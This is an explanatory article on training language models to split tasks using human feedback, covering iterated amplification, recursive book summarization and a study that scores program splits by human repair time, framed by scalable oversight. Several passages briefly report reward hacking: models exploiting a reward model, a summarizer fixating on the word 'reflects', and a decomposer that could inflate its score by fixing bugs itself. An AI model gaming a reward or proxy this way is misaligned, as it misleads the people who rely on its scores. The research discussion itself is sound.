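# Training models to decompose tasks using human feedback

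## What does it mean for a model to learn to split a task?

Task decomposition is the division of a task into smaller tasks, called subtasks, whose results help someone do or check the whole task. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can split a hard task into a set of easier ones, but the set may not be good. Researchers have tried to improve these splits with human feedback, meaning that people judge, edit or work with the splits and the model learns from what they did.

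As a first example, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, asked people to fix incorrect contest programs that a language model had written. In one contest problem, two pirates take coins from a row of n chests. In each move, a pirate picks a number x and takes one coin from each of the chests numbered x, 2x and 2x + 1. The program must print the smallest number of moves that empties every chest, or -1 if that is impossible. For three chests holding 1, 2 and 3 coins, the right answer is 3, but tracing the model's program by hand gives 1.

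Wen and colleagues show two ways to split this program into functions (named blocks of code that each do one job). In the worse split, one function pads the list of chests with zeros and another carries out a single move, while the test for impossible games appears in two places. In the better split, one function reads the input, one decides whether the game can end, and one counts the moves. Someone repairing the better version can quickly confirm that the test for impossible games is right and go straight to the counting function, where the error is.

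The decomposer chooses the subtasks, a solver carries out a subtask, and composition is combining the results into an answer to the larger task. A heuristic decomposition follows a fixed rule, such as one function per loop. A prompted decomposition comes from a model that follows instructions or examples written by the researchers. A learned decomposition comes from a model trained with feedback on earlier splits.

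### The decompose-and-respond procedure

The pirate program existed before anyone split it. A model can also split a task that has no solution yet, and Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, describe that case in general form. Their framework has two operations. To *decompose* is to ask for responses to simpler tasks. To *respond* is to answer a task, given the responses to some number of simpler tasks, possibly none. In outline the procedure is:

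```
do_task(task, answered):
    step = decompose_if_needed(task, answered)
    if step asks for a subtask s:
        r = do_task(s, [])
        return do_task(task, answered + [(s, r)])
    otherwise:
        return answer_directly(task, answered)
```

Wu and colleagues give the example of a research report on climate change interventions. On the first call, the list of answered subtasks is empty, and the model may produce the subtask of listing the most promising interventions. The same procedure runs on that subtask, so the model may split it again, for instance by producing a subtask about how effective it is to reduce food waste. When the list of interventions comes back, the procedure runs again on the original task, now with one answered subtask. If the list includes carbon taxes, the model can produce a subtask about what they would cost, which it had no particular reason to do at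 the start. The model produces only one subtask per call so that later subtasks can depend on earlier results. The loop ends when the model answers the task instead of producing another subtask.

The decomposer therefore also decides when to stop splitting. The larger task receives only each subtask and its response, not the work behind the response, so an error at a lower level can be mistaken for fact.

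Either of the two inner functions can be a trained model or ordinary code. Wu and colleagues' book-summary system used code to cut the text into pieces, and used human feedback to train only the responding step. Strictly speaking, learning to split a task means training `decompose_if_needed`. Wu and colleagues left open how far natural tasks can be split this way.

### Scalable oversight and the two purposes of a split

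Much of the interest in splitting tasks comes from the difficulty of supervising models. Training a model on a task requires a way to tell good performance from bad. A program can do this for the board game Go, and a person can do it for image labelling. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, point to tasks where neither works, such as making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network, because one person can neither do the task nor judge the result. Methods that let people supervise such work are called scalable oversight. Splitting is one candidate method, in which people check the easier subtasks and their judgements are used to supervise the main task.

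It is not yet known how well this works outside experiments. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) says it is unclear whether the existing proposals work for research tasks that lack a well-defined test of success. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such methods in production.

Splitting a task can help a solver succeed, or it can help a person check or repair the result. There is some evidence that the same split does not always do both. Wen and colleagues had GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, write contest programs first in the ordinary way and then divided into functions. The share of programs that passed every test fell from 18.3% to 16.7%, and the average share of tests passed fell from 41.5% to 37.4%. So the modular form, which can make a program easier for a person to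 repair, seems to have made it slightly harder for the model to write. The evidence is thin, because the comparison used a sample of 120 problems and the first drop amounts to two programs. Still, it was one of their reasons for having the model write the program first and split it afterwards.

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) reports a similar conflict in question answering. Reasoning is faithful when the steps a model writes down are the basis of its answer, which matters to anyone who wants to check the answer by reading the steps. Splitting questions into subquestions made the reasoning more faithful than ordinary step-by-step reasoning, but it also made the answers less accurate. The variant in which the model answers each subquestion in isolation had the most faithful reasoning and the least accurate answers. The tests covered one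 model and four sets of questions. The model was prompted to split the questions, and the trade-off might shrink in a model trained to answer this way.

Splitting can also be useful for checking work even when it fails to solve the task. *AGISF Week 4*, a summary of a 2023 course session on AI safety, recalls that Garry Kasparov beat a large online team of amateurs at chess in 1999, and doubts that enough small contributions can always replace one very able mind. But it concludes that splitting is still useful for verifying what human-level systems produce.

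### What people can give as feedback

Kinds of feedback differ in price and in how much they reveal about the split, as opposed to the answer that came out of it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) offers a common way to think about them: each piece of feedback is a choice from a set of options, and people tend to choose options they value more. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) writes the probability of a choice c as

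P(c | w, β) ∝ exp(β · r_w(ψ(c)))

where ψ(c) is the behaviour that the choice stands for, r_w is how much the person values that behaviour, with weights w, and β is how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 the choice is random. Both papers deal with sequences of actions, so the step to splits is an analogy.

**Demonstrations.** The person writes a split, in effect choosing it from all the splits they could have written. This shows the model one acceptable set of subtasks, but not how much worse another set would be. Writing demonstrations is also slow. Wu and colleagues' labelers took about 6.5 minutes to read and summarize a short passage, though they were demonstrating an answer, and a split may take more or less time. People are also not always good at splitting tasks. Wen and colleagues cite a study in which novice programmers' own poor splits hindered their debugging.

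In a **comparison**, the person picks the better of two outputs. Wu and colleagues' labelers took about 1.8 minutes per comparison when they made several for each passage. One comparison carries less than one bit of information, while a written demonstration may carry thousands. But *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that when people perform a task very badly, their comparisons become more informative than their demonstrations. People may well be that bad at hard splits.

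A score can show that two splits are both poor, which a comparison cannot. Scoring takes little extra effort once the person has read the material, and Wu and colleagues' labelers gave scores from 1 to 7 alongside their comparisons. Neither a score nor a comparison shows which subtask was at fault. Both can also easily measure the wrong thing, because a person who sees only the final answer is judging that answer, even if the researcher wants to learn about the split.

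In a **correction**, the person edits the split itself, for instance by adding a subtask that tests for impossible games. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* treats a correction as a local comparison in which the person prefers the edited version to the original. Since most of the split stays the same, the edit shows which part was wrong. The person has to read the whole split and know how to improve it, so a correction presumably takes more effort than a comparison.

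A **repair** changes the flawed solution and leaves the split alone. It shows how far and how fast someone got with the split's help, which Wen and colleagues turn into a number they call assistive value. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) studies six kinds of feedback, none of which is repair time. Collecting repairs is expensive. Wen and colleagues let people stop after 30 minutes on one program, and the whole study still took 177 hours of work at $30 an hour, or about $5,300. Repair times are also noisy. Nobody debugged the same problem twice, so a difference in repair time between two splits of one program could partly reflect a difference between the people doing the repairs.

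**Critiques.** After each repair, Wen and colleagues asked the person who made it how the split had helped or hindered the debugging. One critique of the worse pirate split was that it follows the code's syntax rather than its "logical breakpoints", and that the test for impossible games should be a separate function. Writing a critique adds little work once the repair is done, and it shows which feature of the split the person thinks mattered, though people can be wrong about what slowed them down.

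### How feedback changes a model

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer collects demonstrations and adjusts the model's weights (its internal numerical settings) to make the model more likely to produce them, token by token. A token is a word or part of one.

A reward model is a second model that learns to predict human ratings. It usually gives each output a score, and training adjusts the scores so that the difference between two outputs' scores reflects how likely people are to prefer one to the other. It can then score far more outputs than people could read.

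In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that this works on the whole response and also shows the model what to avoid. Working on the whole response helps when the model is learning to split tasks, because every subtask on a list can be sensible while the list as a whole misses part of the task.

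The reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, however, and a model trained hard against it can find outputs that score well for bad reasons. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

reward(x, y) − λ · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

Here x is the task, y is the output, π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Wu and colleagues mostly used λ = 0.02. They tried starting each round from the previous round's reinforcement-learned model and measuring drift from it, but at one point the model strongly favoured summaries that opened with a character's name and the word "reflects". They went back to using their latest supervised model for both purposes.

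A model can also learn from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. The developer puts earlier splits, with people's reactions to them, before the new task, and the model follows the pattern. Wen and colleagues used only five pairs of better and worse splits. This takes little work, but the model keeps nothing it learned once the examples are removed.

### The credit problem

Suppose the climate report leaves out nuclear power. Perhaps no subtask covered energy sources, which is a fault in the split. Perhaps a subtask covered them but the solver left out nuclear power, or the solver included it and the model dropped it when composing the report. A rater would give the report the same score, say 3 out of 7, in all three cases. If training passes that score back to the decomposer, it may penalize a good split for a solver's mistake.

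Rating each step separately helps in part. Wu and colleagues' labelers judged each summary only against its direct input, even when that input was a set of model-written summaries. This keeps errors in the input from affecting the rating, but it also means a summary can get the top rating for faithfully repeating a falsehood. A fixed rule did the splitting, so none of these ratings trained a model to decompose tasks.

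Another approach is to vary only the split. Wen and colleagues rejected any split program whose outputs on the test cases differed from the original's, so that people working on different splits faced the same errors. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes Puppeteer, a system in which a central model learns from the team's final result which of several other models should take the next turn. The other models stay frozen during training, so a change in results can come only from the central model's choices, but the frozen models' skill also limits how much the system can improve.

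*Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) handles the problem by averaging. For each task, the planner proposes J different splits and tries k different plans for carrying out the subtasks under each split. The method scores each split by the mean result of its k plans, and assigns credit to the planning by comparing plans under the same split. The results come from execution rather than human ratings, which would be hard to collect in such numbers. With four splits and four plans for each, a single task yields sixteen results, and repairing them would take a person a full working day at half an hour each.

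## How did the first systems use human feedback with imitated or fixed splits?

Two early systems split tasks and used human guidance, but neither asked people to judge the splits. In 2018, Christiano and colleagues trained a model to copy an expert's subquestions. In 2021, Wu and colleagues cut books into passages by a fixed rule and used human feedback only to improve the summaries.

### Iterated amplification

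Christiano and colleagues wanted to train a question-answering model, which they call the agent, on questions too hard for a person to answer alone. Their method, iterated amplification, lets the person use copies of the agent as assistants. Someone who can hand out subquestions should answer a little better than the agent does by itself, and the agent then learns to give those better answers without the help. Four processes run side by side:

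1. The person takes a question and puts a fixed number of subquestions to the agent, seeing each answer before choosing the next. The person then answers the original question, and the system stores the whole exchange.
2. A second model, the predictor, learns from these records to produce the person's subquestions and final answers.
3. The predictor takes the person's place on new questions, with the agent still answering the subquestions. This yields a large supply of questions with answers.
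4. The agent learns to give these answers directly, with no subquestions in between.

The paper writes Amplify^H′(X) for the agent X and the predictor H′ working together, and trains X to match their joint answers. The predictor saves the person's time. It only has to learn how to ask subquestions and combine the answers, so it should need far fewer examples than a model that learns the whole task.

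One of the toy tasks, repeated permutation, shows how the agent improves. A permutation is a rule that reshuffles a set of numbers. Here is one for the numbers 1 to 8:

```
x       1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8
σ(x)    4  7  8  6  1  2  3  5
```

The task is to find where a number x ends up after k applications of the rule σ, written σ^k(x). The expert splits this into two steps with half as many applications each, so σ^(2k)(x) becomes σ^k(σ^k(x)), with one extra application at the end if the total is odd. The expert can look up single entries in the table but never reads all of it.

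At first the agent's answers are random, so the combined system can only handle questions the expert can answer without the agent's help. To find σ³(1), the expert looks up 1 → 4, 4 → 6 and 6 → 2, and answers 2. Once the agent has learned to apply σ three times, the expert can find σ⁶(1) by asking for σ³(1), which is 2, and then σ³(2), which is 8. Once the agent has learned to apply σ six times, the expert can find σ¹³(1) by asking for σ⁶(1), which is 8, and σ⁶(8), which is 7, and then looking up 7 → 3. By the end of training, the agent should answer 3 for σ¹³(1) directly.

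An error in one subanswer carries through to the steps that depend on it. If the agent had said that σ³(1) was 7, the expert would have asked for σ³(7), received 5, and given 5 as the answer to σ⁶(1). If two subanswers are each right 95% of the time, independently, both are right only about 90% of the time. Christiano and colleagues saw a small loss of accuracy at each increase in difficulty. They limited it by moving to larger problems only once the agent could predict at least 85% of the answers in its training data.

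They tried the method on five tasks:

| Task | Question | How the expert splits it | Requests to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated permutation | Where does x end up after k applications? | Halve k | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined from other variables? | Look up the definition, then evaluate the variables in it | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values of all inputs matching a pattern add up to? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add | 10,000 |
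| Union find | What label belongs to the group of connected points containing x? | Ask for a point nearer the labelled one, then for the label of its group | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y? | Ask for the first step, then for the remaining distance | 24,000 |

The agent learned all five, at worst modestly more slowly than a model trained on the correct answers. That model needed tens of millions of labelled examples, while iterated amplification needed thousands to tens of thousands of requests to the expert. The agent still trained on a very large number of answers, but the predictor and the agent generated them, which roughly doubled the computation per question.

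The expert in these experiments was a hand-written algorithm, not a person. Christiano and colleagues say the results don't show whether people can split interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy splits that people would produce. They expect realistic tasks to need many more examples. The experiments therefore support a narrower claim, that a model can learn a split much more easily than the task itself when a good split exists and an expert can supply it reliably.

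### Learning a split by imitation

In iterated amplification, only the predictor learns to split tasks, and it learns by imitating the subquestions the expert would ask. Its training doesn't measure whether a different subquestion would have helped more, so there is little reason to expect it to split tasks better than the expert does.

Christiano and colleagues argue that iterated amplification does not need a very good split. It works as long as subanswers help at all, because the agent can learn from even a slightly better answer. If ten copies of the agent working together do 10% better than one copy, that is enough. In the shortest-path task, for example, the expert looks for the first step of a route by asking the agent that same question. The expert gets a second candidate by asking again or by picking a random neighbouring point, and keeps whichever the agent reports as closer. The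 subquestion is no easier than the original, but the answers still improve over time.

The trained agent does not split tasks into subtasks. Christiano and colleagues call the split "an artifact of training" that the method discards, and the agent may solve the task in a very different way. This is an advantage if solving the pieces separately is inefficient, but it leaves anyone checking the agent's answer with no subtasks to inspect.

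More recent work has used imitation to train a decomposer that keeps splitting after training. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store a long text as a variable in a programming environment. The model writes code that inspects the text, cuts it up and calls a language model on the pieces, so it never reads the whole text at once. A large model can do this from instructions alone, but a small one, Qwen3-8B, struggled. Zhang and colleagues trained the small model to imitate 1,000 selected records of a much larger model working this way. Its scores on four benchmarks rose by a median of 28%, although the training tasks came from unrelated domains.

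They trained the small model only in the top-level role of writing code and handing out subtasks, reasoning that answering a subtask is close to what an ordinary model already does. The division of labour was similar in 2018, when the predictor learned to ask questions and the agent learned to answer them. The examples again came from a machine, so neither experiment tested how well a model can learn to split tasks from human demonstrations.

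### A fixed split for whole books

Wu and colleagues describe their book summarizer as a form of iterated amplification with a fixed split, in which training starts from the smallest tasks. A program cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens, preferably at chapter boundaries or blank lines. An average book gives about 200 passages, which are the leaves of a tree of tasks. The model summarizes each passage in at most 128 tokens. The program then joins these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarizes each group, leaving about 20 summaries. Usually two more rounds produce a single summary of the book.

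They needed a tree because their GPT-3 family models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. A passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense on its own, so the model also read as many of its summaries of earlier passages as would fit.

Labelers gave feedback on individual nodes of the tree. Given a passage or a set of joined summaries, they either wrote a summary or compared two of the model's summaries. Wu and colleagues used the written summaries for supervised fine-tuning and the comparisons for reinforcement learning. Rewards did not pass between nodes, so if a bad summary of a passage spoiled the summary above it, the upper summary's low score did not count against the lower one.

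The split made feedback much faster to collect. Labelers took over 12 hours on average to read a whole book and more than another hour to summarize it, over 50 times as long as a single task in the tree. Wu and colleagues estimate that labelers could have summarized at most 2,000 whole books in the time they spent on about 100,000 judgements and demonstrations.

The test used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, none of which the models had seen in training. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15% scored 5. Human-written summaries sometimes got the same scores, but the model's were far worse on average. The largest model did clearly better with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning alone, though the reinforcement learning version had also trained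 on more data.

A separate test on the opening passages of books compared the two methods more fairly. A smaller model trained on about 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons clearly beat one trained on 20,000 demonstrations, even though the mixed data took less time to collect because comparisons are quicker. So human feedback improved the solver, but it is unclear from this test whether it would also improve a decomposer.

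Most of the training used only the beginnings of books. Wu and colleagues call the first 10 to 13 passages, together with the task of joining them, the first subtree. A model trained only on first subtrees summarized whole books about as well as one trained on tasks from all over the tree. This shows that what the model learned at the lower levels carried over to the higher ones, but also that the extra feedback from higher levels brought no measurable improvement. The last model they trained on full trees was noticeably worse than the one before it.

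They had no good explanation for the drop, but they suspected two causes. First, feedback from the upper levels of the tree was noisier, because summaries get worse towards the top and labelers agreed with each other less when working from incoherent summaries. Second, only about a third of the tasks in full-tree training were passages from the book, though passages make up most of the tasks when the model summarizes a real book. They also could not rule out a bug or bad luck.

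### How errors build up

Labelers rated whole-book summaries lower than summaries from any single type of task in the tree. A model can do each task passably and still summarize the book poorly, because mistakes at every level end up in the final text and the model cannot check them against the book at the upper levels.

Training also changes the model's summaries of passages, so its inputs at the next level up differ from those it was trained on. This mismatch is worst late in the book and high in the tree. Wu and colleagues did not measure it systematically, but they found that more training on passages usually led to better-rated summaries one level up. They therefore trained the model on passages first and moved to higher levels when the results looked good enough.

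Some errors come directly from the split. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the passage alone does not, and the model wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". A better solver might have been more cautious, but it could not have determined the answer without more of the chapter.

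Labelers complained most often that the model confused characters and credited them with each other's actions. Long dialogues and unclear pronouns contributed to this, and Wu and colleagues think joining separate summaries probably made it worse. The model also handled flashbacks badly and often listed events without conveying what the book was about. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he was president.

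### What a learned split might fix

Wu and colleagues thought that a learned split might help with some of these problems. They did not test this, but two of their side results suggest that the choice of split matters. In the first, the program chose where to cut the text partly at random, and changing the cuts produced significantly different summaries even when the model itself made no random choices. If some ways of cutting a book are reliably better than others, a decomposer could learn to use them. But the variation may also have been noise, with no kind of cut better on average.

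The second concerns what each subtask asked for. In a trial on 100 questions about books and film scripts, the researchers added the question to every step, so the model looked for an answer in each passage and, if it found none, summarized whatever was relevant. The cuts stayed the same and only the wording of the subtasks changed. By the researchers' own count, the final texts contained correct answers to 29 of the questions, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries. The test was small, and the model has to go through the whole book again for every new question, but the result is a reason to let a decomposer choose the subtasks as well as the places to cut.

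A learned decomposer might have avoided the *Pride and Prejudice* mistake by keeping the scene in one piece, or by asking what the characters were doing at the time. Wu and colleagues doubted that a learned decomposer would help when important information is spread thinly. Suppose resentment builds between two characters through dozens of small remarks, each too minor for a chapter summary. A decomposer could ask about the resentment in every chapter, but only if it already suspected the resentment existed. A similar problem arises with mystery novels, where a detail in chapter two may not matter until chapter thirty.

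They also suggested keeping the split but letting the labeler or the model consult the original text whenever the summaries are confusing or contradict each other. The 2,048-token limit made this impractical at the time. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, tried a similar approach on novels and court documents, using Meta's Llama 3.1 models. They found that adding relevant source text when merging summaries generally beat plain merging, which can amplify false statements at each level. The version that most often scored best gave the model both the lower summaries and sentences taken from the source. These results come from automatic scores, not human readers, but they suggest that some of the 2021 system's errors arose because the upper levels had no access to the book's text.

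### Does cutting up the text still help?

Models can now process far more than 2,048 tokens. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, which can both process all of *The Count of Monte Cristo* (almost 600,000 tokens) at once. Developers no longer have to split a book to summarize it, so the question is whether splitting it still gives better results.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, compare a system's score with the ideal score and break the ratio into three factors:

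ρ_system = ρ_task × ρ_aggregator × ρ_model

The first factor, ρ_task, is the share of the ideal score that remains after the split with perfect solvers and composition. The second is the share that remains after the actual composition of perfect pieces, and the third, ρ_model, is the share that remains after the solvers' mistakes. If each factor is 0.9, the system keeps about 73% of the ideal score. Scattered signs of resentment would mean a low ρ_task, which a better solver cannot raise. Smaller pieces tend to raise ρ_model, because models make more mistakes on longer texts, but they can lower ρ_task. The factors are hard to observe separately, so Xu and colleagues varied the size of the pieces and measured the total score.

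Their results for Llama 3.1 70B on inputs of 128,000 tokens show both effects. ROUGE measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. In the other task, the model reads a script and identifies a character whose name the researchers have hidden.

| How the model read the text | Summary (ROUGE) | Naming the hidden character (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 0.19 | 0.18 |
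| In pieces of 64,000 tokens | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| In pieces of 8,000 tokens | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| In pieces of 1,000 tokens | 0.16 | 0.04 |

Cutting the text into medium-sized pieces improved the summaries but badly hurt the character task, which depends on connecting remarks from all over the script. The smallest pieces, closest in size to the 600-token passages of 2021, gave worse summaries than reading everything at once. This suggests that 600 tokens is a poor choice for a model that can read more. It doesn't prove that the 2021 system would have done better with larger passages, because Wu and colleagues trained their model for its task and gave it summaries of earlier passages.

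Xu and colleagues' system also had a prompted decomposer that rewrote the subtasks. When the task was to find the second-smallest number in a long list, the decomposer had each solver return the two smallest numbers in its piece. Returning only the second-smallest number from each piece could miss the answer, since the two smallest numbers in the list might be in different pieces. The rewritten subtasks gave clearly better results than passing the original question to every solver.

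There is similar evidence for a newer model than the 2024 ones in that study. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5 on OOLONG, a benchmark whose questions depend on almost every line of the input. The inputs were 131,000 tokens long, well within GPT-5's limit of 272,000. GPT-5 scored 44.0 when it read the text directly and 56.0 when it wrote code to split the text and call a smaller model on the pieces. It scored only 36.0 with the code but without those calls, so the gain seems to come from using the smaller model on the pieces. The test had only 50 questions, so the 12-point gap amounts to about six of them. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated the experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, reports that recursion can also lead to redundant calls, broken output formats and long delays.

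Reading the whole text may still be better for questions about a single fact. *Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents* (2026) tested a system that looks up a few passages, well under 1% of each novel, before answering. It scored lower than frontier models that read the whole book, although the comparison is rough because the books and the answering models differed.

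Models that can read a whole novel can also produce unbalanced summaries. In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) had nine models summarize 150 novels, then matched each summary sentence to the chapters it described. The models, which included Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 5.4, can all read more than 500,000 tokens. Compared with the human-written plot summaries on Wikipedia, their summaries gave too much space to the ends of the books. Wu and colleagues' labelers had the opposite complaint, that the model dwelt on earlier material. Hicke and colleagues did not test whether cutting the novels up would even out the coverage.

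None of these studies repeats the 2021 test, in which people who had read the book rated the summaries. The limit on how much text a model can read was also only part of the supervision problem, because a labeler still needs about 12 hours to read a novel. With a tree of summaries, someone who doubts a statement can often trace it to the original passage and check it. They can't do this with a summary written in one pass unless the model also cites its sources.

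## How can human repair work be turned into a training signal?

The 2021 book summarizer used human feedback to improve the solver and a fixed rule to split the task. Wen and colleagues instead used people's repairs to improve the split, and they kept the solver's work as it was, errors included.

GPT-4 first writes a solution to a programming contest problem, and a decomposer rewrites it as functions, each with a short description of its subtask. A person then receives the problem, a few example tests and the rewritten program, and tries to repair the program so that it passes a larger set of hidden tests. Repair is a sensible task for people because, on 18 problems that GPT-4 had failed, programmers got better results in less time by repairing its programs than by writing their own.

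### Assistive value

The formula for assistive value, the score that Wen and colleagues compute from a repair, is

η(A_d) = ∫₀ᵀ eval(A_d^t) dt

Here A_d is the decomposed program, and A_d^t is that program after a person has worked on it for time t. eval is the share of unit tests the program passes, from 0 to 1. A unit test runs the program on one input and compares the output with the right answer. T is the length of the period over which the program is scored. η is the area under the graph of pass rate against time, so a decomposition scores well if the pass rate rises early or rises far.

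Suppose three people each spend up to 30 minutes repairing the same program, and each has a different split of it:

| Split | Pass rate over time | Calculation | Assistive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 until minute 20, then 0.7 | 0.4 × 20 + 0.7 × 10 | 15.0 |
| B | 0.4 until minute 8, 0.7 until minute 18, then 1.0 | 0.4 × 8 + 0.7 × 10 + 1.0 × 12 | 22.2 |
| C | 0.4 until minute 5, then 0.9 | 0.4 × 5 + 0.9 × 25 | 24.5 |

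The highest possible value is 30, for a program that passes every test from the start. Split C scores highest, although only split B leads to a fully correct program. A contest would reject the program from split C.

A stricter version of eval could give 1 to a program that passes every test and 0 to any other. Split B would then score 12, and A and C would both score 0. The split that led to a working program gets the highest score, but the scores don't show how much further the person with split C got than the person with split A.

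The choice of T also affects which split ranks higher. If the pass rates stayed where they were at minute 30, split B would match split C at minute 53 and lead after that. Wen and colleagues give no value for T. Their instructions let people stop after 30 minutes, but they report that some repairs took more than an hour.

Assistive value is therefore a proxy for what a programmer wants, which is to get a correct program quickly. The pass rate also depends on which tests someone wrote, and a person can raise it by patching a common special case without finding the main error. But assistive value is closer to usefulness than a rating is, because it measures what people achieved with a decomposition rather than what they thought of it.

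### From repairs to five examples

For each program, Wen and colleagues sampled five decompositions by prompting three models: GPT-4, the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo, and Code-LLaMA-13B, a much smaller open model for writing code.

The repairers were 30 Python programmers, most of them college students. Eleven were experts who could solve the hard problems on the practice site LeetCode, and six of those had won medals at national or international olympiads. The other 19 could solve medium problems but rarely hard ones. While repairing a program, the repairers could submit new versions, see how many tests each version passed, and run their own tests. Afterwards they listed the bugs they had fixed and wrote a critique of the split.

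The researchers then looked for pairs of splits with a large gap in assistive value and critiques that agreed, meaning that what one person liked about the better split was what another found lacking in the worse one. The two splits of the pirate program formed one such pair. The person who critiqued the worse split asked for a separate function to test for impossible games, and the person who repaired the better split found that function helpful.

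The second condition guards against differences between the repairers. If both name the same feature of the splits, that feature is more likely to have caused the gap than one person's slowness. But a split that helps for a reason nobody notices can never become an example.

Wen and colleagues matched the critiques by hand and kept five pairs. A larger study could automate this step, since GPT-3.5-turbo's labels for whether critiques matched were the same as theirs on all 50 pairs in a test set.

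Each example contains the problem, the two splits and the critique, but not the assistive values. The measurements determine only which split counts as better. Five of these choices carry at most five bits of information, so most of what the model can learn from people is in the critiques. In effect, the repair work selected critiques that the measured results supported.

### Critique, refine and rank

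The decomposer consists of three models. Each is GPT-4 with a different prompt, and all three prompts draw on the same five pairs:

1. The critique model reads the problem and an ordinary prompted split, and predicts what a person would criticize about the split.
2. The refine model reads the problem, the split and the critique, and rewrites the split. Its prompt tells it to change nothing unrelated to the critique.
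3. The rank model reads the problem and two splits, and predicts which would help a person more. The system uses it to choose the final split from several refined ones.

The critique is ordinary text, so a user can edit it before the second step, for example to ask that a particular loop be moved into its own function. GPT-4's weights don't change throughout.

The system rejects any split that changes the program's outputs on the test cases. After eight failed retries, it gives the person the original program. 98.8% of GPT-4's prompted splits matched the original program, as did 92.9% of Code-LLaMA-13B's. Without this check, a decomposer could raise its assistive value by fixing the error itself. That would be welcome in practice, but the score would no longer measure the quality of the split. The check covers only the test inputs, so the split program might still behave differently from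 the original on other inputs.

Wen and colleagues tested whether the critique step helped by removing it and having the model refine splits directly. The rank model ranked the split made with a critique higher in 58.8% of comparisons and the split made without one higher in 35.3%.

This is weak evidence that critiques make splits more useful, because nobody repaired programs with the two sets of splits. The rank model is a reasonable substitute for that test, since its choices matched measured assistive value on 78.1% of test pairs. But it was trained on the same critiques as the critique model, so it may rank splits that follow the critiques' advice higher whether or not the advice helps. The sample may also have been small, because 10 wins, 6 losses and 1 tie would give the same percentages.

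### What the splits learned to do

Wen and colleagues read the repairs and critiques to see how the splits had changed. They found that the learned splits often isolate boundary conditions, the special cases at the edges of a problem, which tend to be simpler than the main logic. In one test problem about piles, the learned split had functions called `check_zero_piles` and `check_same_piles`. Seeing these two special cases, people quickly realized that the program needed a third.

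The learned splits also moved code that people find difficult, such as nested loops and binary search, into separate functions, and made the program's overall plan easier to see. One program had to work out the state of a set of doors, and its learned split used `toggle_doors` for the whole set and `toggle_single_door` for each door. A person could tell from the function names alone that the program handled each door independently, which was a mistake because the doors in the problem affect one another.

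The learned splits were somewhat finer than prompted ones on both of the study's collections of contest problems. They averaged 4.3 functions instead of 2.9 on Code-Contests, and 3.1 instead of 2.8 on APPS. People repaired more programs with the learned splits, but the study did not test which of these changes was responsible.

It is also unclear how much of this the model worked out from the examples. The pirate critique in its prompt includes explicit advice to put boundary conditions in separate functions and present clear high-level logic. A model that follows written instructions well would behave similarly. If the model was only following this advice, then humans contributed good advice about splitting programs, and the repair times were evidence that it was sound.

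### Distillation into a smaller model

Calling GPT-4 several times for every program is expensive, and it ties the method to a company's product. Wen and colleagues therefore distilled the system, which means that they trained a smaller model to imitate its outputs. They collected problems, initial programs and the splits that the rank model had selected, and used them for supervised fine-tuning of Code-LLaMA-13B. Training minimizes

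L = −Σₜ log π_θ(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, A, P)

where P is the problem, A is the initial program, yₜ is token t of the selected split, and θ stands for the small model's weights. A lower L means that the model finds the selected split more probable. After training, the small model writes a split in one pass, with no separate critique or ranking.

Only this part of the study changed a model's weights through training, and people's judgements influenced that training only indirectly. Repairs determined the five pairs, the pairs shaped GPT-4's outputs, and the small model learned to copy those outputs.

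The rank model rated the distilled model's splits much higher than Code-LLaMA-13B's prompted splits and moderately higher than GPT-4's. But the rank model had also selected the training examples, so the distilled model may partly have learned to produce splits that the rank model rates highly. In a second test that avoids this problem, AI models were more accurate at judging and repairing programs with the distilled model's splits than with prompted splits from either Code-LLaMA-13B or GPT-4. No people repaired programs with the distilled model's splits.

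Wen and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning, but they suggest it as a next step because the rank model predicts assistive value well. Since human repairs are slow, the rank model would have to supply most of the scores. The decomposer would then be trained to maximize predicted assistive value, and assistive value is itself only a proxy for useful help.

### The need for a checker

The whole method relies on unit tests. They supply the pass rate in the formula and confirm that a split has not changed the program. They also show the repairers, after each submission, whether a change worked and whether the program is finished. Many tasks for which people want scalable oversight, such as making economic policy, have nothing comparable.

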